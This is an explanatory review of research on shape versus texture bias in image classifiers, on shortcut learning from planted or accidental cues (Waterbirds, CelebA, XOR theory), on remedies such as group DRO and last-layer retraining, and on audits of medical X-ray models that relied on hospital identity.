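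The researchers trained networks on every combination of the three changes to find out which ones mattered. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73% and sharpness alone gave 41%, compared with 85% for all three. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Networks that received the same degradations in a shuffled order gave fewer shape answers, especially in the middle and late stages of training.

Lu and colleagues also used pictures of scenes whose overall arrangement forms a simple shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, one trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%, and one trained with the strongest infant sequence in 36.2%. A network can therefore do well on the conflict pictures and still be poor at recognising a shape from its overall arrangement.

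### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

The robustness that Geirhos and colleagues attribute to shape bias may instead come from the variety of the stylised pictures. Training on varied pictures might make a network more robust whether it relies on shape or texture. Separating the two explanations requires increasing shape bias without adding painted styles.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did this with edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. Each network labelled about 87% of clean images correctly. The table shows the networks' answers on 100 conflict pictures and their average accuracy on the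 ImageNet-C corruptions. Shape bias is calculated from those answers with Geirhos and colleagues' formula.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
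| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Blending photographs into the stylised edge maps brought texture back and cut the shape bias from 90% to 63%, but gave the highest accuracy on these images. Shape bias alone therefore doesn't make a network robust, and four of the other networks had more of it than the most robust one.

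Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, but the original formula gives the opposite order. They compared only the number of shape answers, 46 against 34, whereas the formula also counts texture answers, which the second network almost never gave. The percentages also rest on only 35 to 67 answers per network, so small differences between them mean little.

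The main pattern held in larger tests. With 200 classes, accuracy on corrupted images was 35.8% after ordinary training and 52.4% after training on stylised photographs. Training on edge maps followed by stylised photographs produced the most shape answers, but accuracy was 47.7%. Results were similar for ResNet-50 and two other designs. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised pictures help because they add variety to the training data while staying close to natural images, and that the rise in shape bias is a by-product. However, edge maps look so unlike photographs that training on them might lower accuracy and hide some benefit of shape bias.

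Other ways of raising shape bias have also failed to bring robustness. Wolff and colleagues raised OpenCLIP's shape bias by blurring the test images, but its accuracy on a collection of 17 sets of distorted or altered images fell from 78% to 72%. Jaini and colleagues added the noise used in diffusion models to a ResNet-50's training and test images. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy on the same collection fell from 56% to 43%. Lu and colleagues report that their networks resisted corruptions and attacks better, but these networks were trained on degraded images, so the gain could come from that training rather than from shape bias.

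Comparisons across many models also give mixed results. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with a higher shape bias usually coped better with changes of style and worse with noise. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), adversarially trained networks resisted attacks best when their shape bias was about 50%. That study also found a strong negative correlation between shape bias and clean accuracy, the opposite of the result for 624 models. Hermann and colleagues had found that shape bias rose with accuracy across 16 architectures trained in the same way, but fell as accuracy rose when the researchers varied the training images for a single architecture. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what makes the models differ.

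In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) substantially raised a network's shape bias by training it on photographs partly to copy the answers of a second network, which had learned from event-camera data. An event camera records only changes in brightness and so picks out edges. The first network was also more robust to high-frequency noise, severe JPEG compression and very small adversarial perturbations. It did worse than an ordinary network on heavily pixelated images, which break up edges, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. The researchers caution that a preference for shape on conflict pictures does not prove that a network relies less on texture elsewhere.

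Whether shape bias helps also depends on what a network has to distinguish. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary network with one whose filters sample points further apart, which increases shape bias. After they retrained only the last layer of each, the shape-biased network scored higher than the ordinary one on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%). It scored lower on photographs of dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%), many of which have similar outlines but different coats.

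## Images from which shape or texture has been removed

To measure how much a network depends on a cue, researchers remove that cue from pictures, leave the others in place and record how far accuracy falls. Conflict pictures can't measure this because they only show which cue the network follows when two disagree. Suppose a network can recognise cats equally well by outline or by fur, but follows the fur whenever the two disagree. Its shape bias is zero, yet it would still recognise a cat with blurred fur.

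As with the silhouettes and line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues tried first, a network may fail such a test only because the images differ from those it was trained on. Success is easier to interpret, because a network that still gives the right label evidently doesn't need what was removed.

### Silhouettes and outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on pictures with almost no surface detail. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. On black silhouettes of 40 objects, VGG-19 was correct for 20 and AlexNet for 15. When the silhouettes were reduced to outlines, VGG-19 recognised only three. Changing the silhouettes' colours also affected recognition, although the colours were unrelated to the objects' identities.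 VGG-19 recognised nine in red on white and seven in white on black.

The networks were therefore using something about the contours. Baker and colleagues suspected short stretches of edge rather than the overall shape, because a bear drawn with straight edges received labels such as "warplane" and "studio couch". They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and rearranged the parts of each so that most local edges survived but the overall shape did not. The correct label stayed in the top five for five of them, and for the sixth, a shirt, the network output "sweatshirt". Ten students recognised 28% of the rearranged silhouettes when given one second to look, and 37% with no time limit.

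The researchers then kept the overall shapes and gave the contours a sawtooth edge. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the network could no longer classify them correctly. The sample was small and favourable, since it consisted of six pictures that the network already recognised. The rearrangement also had some effect on the network. On average, it gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability when the parts were in their proper places.

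### Networks that see only small patches

A network can classify many ImageNet pictures without using overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 to gather evidence from small patches and ignore where in the picture they lie. When this network, called BagNet, used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard picture, the correct label was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet.

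*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports the stricter measure of how often a model's top label is correct. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches scored 64%, one with 9-pixel patches scored 46%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76%. A 9-by-9-pixel patch covers less than a five-hundredth of the picture.

A network can therefore label most ImageNet photographs, at least roughly, without using information about how an object's parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge suggest that ordinary deep networks work in much the same way and owe their higher accuracy mostly to better fine-tuning. The BagNet results show that this strategy can work, but they don't show that ordinary networks use it. They also don't separate texture from shape, since a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak as well as fur.

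### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues:

1. The texture images also carried colour and pieces of shape, so a "texture" answer need not come from texture.
2. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the picture.
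3. People answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Independent work supports the second objection. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that shape bias on conflict pictures rose substantially across 86 models when the background texture was masked out. Baker and colleagues had also filled their 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects and left the backgrounds blank. VGG-19's top label matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. The third objection is harder to assess. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but it included no conflict pictures, so it cannot show how much the icons had mattered.

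Their experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To remove overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, their term for the form of an object's parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

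| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small tiles hurt the basic ResNet-50 more than smoothing did. A network that depended mainly on texture should have shown the opposite pattern, because smoothing removes texture, while fur and feathers survive inside a tile. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance. The newer recipe, which trains for longer and varies the images more, raised the figure for the same architecture from 28% to 62%. Some of that gain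 may come from familiarity, since newer recipes include image changes that resemble the shuffled tiles.

The gap between 80% and 28% probably exaggerates the difference between the two cues, because the researchers removed more of one than of the other. By their own measurements, the filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about a fifth of the edge structure. Shuffling also adds artificial borders between tiles. Drawing the borders of an 8 by 8 grid over unshuffled pictures reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling the tiles reduced it to 7%, so the borders explain some of the drop but not most of it.

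The networks scored 28% partly because they got credit only when they gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting their most probable category as the answer raises the score to 36%, which is still far below the human figure.

The 16 categories were also easy to tell apart, and a ResNet-50 had labelled most of the photographs with high confidence. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Texture therefore matters more when the classes are finer, though local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 classes. The exceptions include zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls.

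A network's reliance on a cue also depends partly on its training data and task, so a result from ImageNet need not hold for medical scans. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the medical datasets, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing away texture hurt the satellite networks most, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Pretraining on ImageNet made satellite classifiers less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour, in some cases by up to 20%.

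### What a ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* points out, a network that gives the shape answer for 8% of pictures and the texture answer for 2% scores 80%. A network that gives them for 80% and 20% gets the same score, although it recognises the shape or texture in ten times as many pictures.

The conflict test also considers only 16 categories. If a network's first three choices are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". With all 1,000 labels allowed, convolutional networks identified the shape in the conflict pictures 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Restricting the answers to the 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The test restricts the answers because the people in the original experiment also had only 16 categories to choose from.

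REFINED-BIAS is a set of 6,000 pictures in which shape and texture appear separately. The shape pictures are white contours on black, including lines inside the object, and the texture pictures are made of rearranged patches from the object's interior. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures when any label was allowed. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, compared with 78% and 42% on the conflict pictures.

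The improvement comes only partly from cleaner pictures. The researchers also chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. When they used less distinctive categories, training methods meant to encourage shape preference no longer increased it significantly. The new scores therefore apply to favourable cases, and they compare the shapes of some objects with the textures of others.

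In place of one ratio, the benchmark gives separate scores for shape and texture:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

A correct label scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second and 0.01 if ranked hundredth. The separate scores can change the interpretation of a high shape bias, as with these versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape bias on conflict pictures | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
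|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget of 5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| A newer recipe with mixed images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Adversarial training more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it worse at recognising both shape and texture. The newer training recipe made the network much better at recognising both but hardly changed its shape bias. The ordinary network recognised shape and texture about equally well, which is consistent with its preference for texture when the two conflict.

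The researchers argue that their benchmark is more reliable partly because it measures a stronger shape preference in models trained with methods they expected to increase that preference. This is weak support because their expectation could be wrong.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

White contours and shuffled tiles do not directly test whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. A contour picture contains small curves and corners as well as an overall form, and a network may recognise the object from the curves and corners alone. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make visual anagrams, pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

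The test has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal. The two pictures in a pair show different animals made from the same pieces. A network gets credit only if it labels both correctly, and independent guesses would do this about 1% of the time. A classifier that ignored how the pieces were arranged would give both pictures the same label and always score zero. Making a network rely less on texture can't raise its score unless it also recognises the arrangements.

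An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the joins between neighbouring pieces are not enough to identify the answer. A vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although the two have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The best models approached the human score.

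Adversarial training and training on stylised pictures both increased shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. The two measures had a correlation of 0.64 across all 86 models. The better recognition of white contours by networks trained on stylised pictures therefore does not necessarily come from better processing of whole objects.

The researchers also studied how DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer that scored 61.1%, recognises the anagrams. Its score collapsed when they let each patch draw information only from patches one or two steps away, most of all when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking the nearby patches and keeping the distant ones made little difference. Recognising the anagrams thus depends on combining information across the picture.

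However, the anagrams look like paintings, and a broad collection of web images probably contains many more paintings than ImageNet does. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how many paintings were in their training data.

### Whether local shape is texture

The studies disagree partly because they draw the line between shape and texture differently. If the texture image is a picture full of bottles and a network answers "bottle" because of the bottle necks, Geirhos and colleagues count that as a texture answer, while Burgert and colleagues would call it reliance on local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that Geirhos and colleagues' result may reflect this kind of reliance.

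*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* defines texture as a pattern that repeats across a surface, and shape as a structure that doesn't repeat, such as the face of a clock. By that definition, a cheetah's spots are texture. Burgert and colleagues remove texture with a bilateral filter, which they acknowledge leaves some behind. The filter preserves strong edges, so bold markings like the cheetah's spots can survive it, and a network that used them would seem not to need texture.

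When style transfer gives an image the shape of one object and the texture of another, ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture, which supports the narrow form of the original claim. The broader claim that these networks depend on fine surface texture and make little use of shape does not hold. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on the 16 categories after the images were smoothed, but lost most of it when the parts of objects were broken up.

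The evidence is stronger for a different weakness, that these networks make poor use of how an object's parts fit together. The results from Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes and from the anagrams both suggest this. The 83% that ResNet-50 kept after the 3 by 3 shuffle is much weaker evidence, since people kept 97%. People can recognise an object by its overall shape but can also manage without it, so a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of whether a network could have used the missing cue. The architecture alone doesn't seem to determine the weakness, since the two similar transformers scored very differently on the anagrams.

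## Training sets with a planted shortcut

The tests with silhouettes, shuffled tiles and anagrams used networks already trained on photographs, so nobody had controlled how well each cue predicted the label during training. Researchers can control this by planting a shortcut: they add a cue to the training images that matches the label as often as they choose, then change that relationship in the test images. If a network relies on the cue, its accuracy falls when the cue is random, and falls further when the cue indicates the wrong class. The digits that Tsoy and Konstantinov blended into CIFAR-10 images are one such cue.

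### When an easy cue and a hard cue both work

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made each training image by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. After training, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test images. Shuffling the photographs left accuracy almost unchanged, but shuffling the digits reduced it to about 50%, no better than guessing. The networks had ignored the photographs, although networks trained on the photographs alone can tell cars from trucks well.

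Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias. They measure a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the best boundary that separates the classes using that cue alone. In some of their tests with artificial data, networks relied on the simplest cue even when a more complex one predicted the label better, so the bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Combining several networks or using adversarial training did not reliably remove it. They suggest the bias also helps explain adversarial examples, because an attacker only has to change one cue if the answer depends on it alone.

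In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen looked for a way to tell in advance which of two equally predictive cues a network would use. They trained linear classifiers to read each cue from the activations of an untrained network. The cue that the classifiers read more easily was usually the one the network represented more strongly after training. In some cases, an easy cue with only a weak link to the label suppressed a harder cue that predicted the label well.

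In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data with two cues, one more predictive and the other more available, and measured how much more each model relied on the more available cue than that cue's predictivity justified. Linear models showed little excess reliance, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it. Making a cue more available in realistic images also increased reliance on it.

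In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images in which every cue matched the label perfectly. The test images combined the cues in new ways, and the researchers scored the same answers several times, each time treating a different cue as the correct one. Networks mostly followed colour in drawings of simple shapes, and ethnicity rather than age or gender in photographs of faces. Networks that used the favoured cues also occupied a much larger share of the space of possible weights, so training was more likely to end at one of them. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the favoured cues having shorter descriptions, but nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a cue in a photograph, so that part of the explanation relies on estimates.

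Equally reliable cues also had very different effects in an independent test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on small datasets in which the cue matched the class 98% of the time. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and cue in the test images. It was 1.8% when the cue was the brightness of the background, 7.3% when it was the opacity of a watermark, and 38.2% when it was a person's gender and the task was to recognise blond hair. The tasks also differed in how hard the intended cue was to learn, so the availability of the planted cue may not explain the whole difference.

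### Waterbirds

The best-known dataset with a planted shortcut is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
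|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it would mislabel every bird on the wrong background. Smaller failures are even harder to see in the average. A classifier that was right on 69% of waterbirds on land and made no other mistakes would still have an average accuracy of 99.6% on data with these proportions.

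Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 84.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the cue. Average accuracy there was 95.0% and worst-group accuracy was 57.6%.

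Published average accuracies depend on how much weight each group gets. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) weighted the groups by their share of the training set, which makes the average less sensitive to the small groups. They trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds and found that average accuracy stayed high even with very small subsets, while worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. A random tenth of the training set contains only five or six waterbirds on land. When they chose the tenth by other methods, networks with similar average accuracy had very different worst-group accuracies.

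### Why the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out mathematically how a small network comes to depend on a planted shortcut. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third value is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, which form the minority group. The remaining values are random.

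The first two values are useful only together, so the network has to learn how they combine, while the third is useful by itself. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent trains both layers on new examples at each step.

At first, all the network's scores are close to zero. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut soon takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, and then grows by a roughly constant percentage per step. The weights for the XOR rule can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is about √d times smaller, or ten times smaller for 100 values. The network soon labels nearly every example by the shortcut.

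The shortcut then starts to hold the XOR rule back. Let γ be the network's score for an example multiplied by the correct label, so that a large positive γ means a confident correct answer. The example's influence on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^γ)

which is 0.5 when γ is 0 and only 0.007 when γ is 5. Once the shortcut gives confident correct answers for the majority of examples, those examples have almost no further influence. The minority examples still do, because the network gets them wrong, but there are too few of them to teach it the XOR rule.

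LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority. This happens even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The proof of suppression requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it does not directly cover datasets like Waterbirds, where the share is fixed at 5%.

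When they made the correlation weaker in simulations, the network did learn the XOR rule later in training. Some hidden units then carried the rule and others the shortcut, which the network kept. In a simplified analysis of a single unit, the XOR weights eventually grow at a rate proportional to

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so the intended rule grows less than a quarter as fast with 1%. Whether a network learns it may therefore depend on how long the network trains as well as the data.

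### Where in the network the shortcut lies

LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has a single hidden layer, but a deep network could learn a shortcut in its early layers, its late layers or both. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by swapping layers between networks trained on clean images, where the cue has no link with the class, and networks trained on images with the shortcut. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10, and divided each of four architectures into six blocks of layers.

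They made two measurements, both using clean test images:

- For encoding, they combined early blocks trained on clean images with later blocks trained on shortcut images. If this network makes fewer errors than one trained entirely on shortcut images, the difference shows how much the early blocks of the latter had encouraged reliance on the shortcut.
- For forgetting, they combined early blocks trained on shortcut images with later blocks trained on clean ones. If this network makes more errors than one trained entirely on clean images, its early blocks have lost information about the intended cue.

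Suppose the error rate is 10% after training on clean images and 40% after training on shortcut images, an increase of 30 points. If the first combination has an error rate of 25%, its early blocks account for 15 of those points, or half, through encoding. If the second has an error rate of 16%, the early blocks account for 6 points, or a fifth, through forgetting. Moving the line between early and later blocks one block at a time shows how much each block adds.

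Blocks trained separately might not work together, which would cause errors unrelated to the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore trained each combined network alongside an ordinary one. They updated both networks at every step on the two versions of the same images and copied the shared blocks across, which let the other blocks adapt gradually.

The early layers contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut, and the late layers mostly to forgetting the intended cue. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and in most cases the blocks' separate contributions did not add up to 100%, so the interaction between layers matters. The pattern varied widely. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset and architecture explained 87.0% of the variation in where encoding took place. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a remedy aimed at particular layers would have to be chosen separately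 for each dataset and architecture.

### Three remedies

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains for the worst group instead of the average. Sagawa and colleagues used it on Waterbirds. It looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over groups g of E_g[L(θ, x, y)]

where L is the loss and E_g its average over group g. The objective resembles that of adversarial training, with the worst group in place of the worst perturbation. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of the groups with high loss, then updates the network on the weighted sum of the group losses.

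This method can fail if a large network memorises the small groups. The loss on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land then falls to zero, but the network still misclassifies new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong penalties on large weights and stopped training early. They also added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest.

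*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) finds the difficult images without group labels. The method trains an ordinary network briefly and lists the training images that network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the full set, counting the listed images many times over. This works if the first network learns the shortcut before the intended cue, because its mistakes will then mostly be on images that contradict the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof supports that assumption for XOR.

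Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed the remedy that needs the least computation of the three in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group, preferably images the network has not seen. The method, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that the earlier layers have learned the intended cue and that the last layer merely gives it too little weight. This assumption fits the simulations in which separate hidden units carried the XOR rule and the shortcut. It fails if the shortcut has stopped the network from learning the intended cue at all.

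| Method | Group labels for training images | Group labels for validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All of them | Yes, to choose settings |
| Just Train Twice | None | Yes, to choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining | Only for the small balanced set | Yes, to choose settings |

### How the remedies fared

Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under much harder conditions than the methods' inventors had. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an image generator to alter each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the class has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, as an example that contradicts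 the shortcut.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for versions of four datasets with a 98% link between cue and class. It also includes a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading cue that occurs naturally.

| Task and misleading cue | No remedy | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
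| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of a follicle; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The researchers chose settings by the mean of the four group accuracies. Across the nine versions of the datasets, last-layer retraining raised this mean by an average of 4.2 percentage points, group DRO by 6.6 and counterfactual distillation by 19.4.

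The comparison favoured counterfactual distillation. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so the method had information the others lacked. Bender is also one of its inventors. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but it was used here to repair one that had already fitted the training images. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, and on most datasets the network already labelled all 32 of them correctly, leaving almost no loss to learn from. It did best on the follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still got some of them wrong.

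With two validation images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The problem was worst for methods with many settings to tune, because a search over many versions is likely to find one that gets both images right by luck.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender did not. On Waterbirds, without any group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, barely above the 69.1% for ordinary training. They quote a published figure of 86.7% for the method when its settings are chosen using group labels on the validation set. On CelebA, the figures were 48.3% without those labels and 81.1% with them, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. The runs come from different experiments, so the gaps are not exact, but much of the method's success seems to depend on validation group labels, even though it does not use group labels in training.

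In a paper proposing a competing method, Gourabathina and colleagues report that last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds. They list this run as using no group labels, but the original procedure needs them, so they presumably tested a variant. Their own method reached 90.1%, also without group labels. It leaves the network unchanged and adds a correction to the network's scores. The correction is limited to the few directions in the last layer of features along which images with low-confidence correct labels vary most.

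### Cues that nobody planted

In an experiment with a planted cue, researchers choose how strongly the cue is linked to the class, and they usually use one main cue with two possible values. Such experiments show what networks do when an easy and reliable shortcut exists, but they cannot show how many natural datasets contain one or how networks behave when dozens of weak cues overlap. Planting the cue also lets researchers label the groups, and most of the remedies depend on those labels.

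Group DRO does not protect a group that nobody knows exists. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, however the data is divided into groups, there is at least one group on which group DRO can do worse than ordinary training if that group is left off the list, unless ordinary training already does as well as possible on the remaining groups. The proof does not imply that leaving out a group always harms it.

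Finding the groups automatically is harder in realistic images. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked training images by how often a network learned and then forgot them, to see whether images that contradict the shortcut would come first. With 100% as a perfect ranking, this method scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random order, and 35.9% on MetaShift, a set of natural photographs, compared with 30.4% for a random order. Rankings by the network's error and by its uncertainty did clearly better than chance on all of the study's five datasets. Choosing difficult images could also weaken the link between cue and label in the training set, but did not reliably make the resulting networks robust.

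Delzer and Bender tried spectral relevance analysis, which groups images by the features that contributed most to the network's answer. It recovered the groups almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the small groups had the right cue label, and for gender it produced no usable groups. The researchers usually had to mark out the clusters by eye, and they knew which cue they were looking for.

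The analysis also revealed cues that the researchers had not planted. Some of the tissue images had a black bar across them, and in one version of the dataset these images all belonged to the same class. In the hair-colour dataset, the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either cue, so they could not measure how much their networks relied on the cues.

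## Audits of medical and other applied systems

Delzer and Bender found that some of their tissue images contained black bars that nobody had planted. Medical data contain many such cues, because hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and how they mark and store images. Auditors of a medical model must therefore find out which cues exist as well as whether the model uses them.

Most of the audits below measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.

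### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

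A network trained to detect pneumonia on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test. By a rough calculation, in nearly three quarters of the pairs of images that this AUC compares, the one with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. On images from one hospital at a time, where this can't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than within either of its own hospitals, and the 0.931 was misleading because it included pairs that could be ranked by hospital alone.

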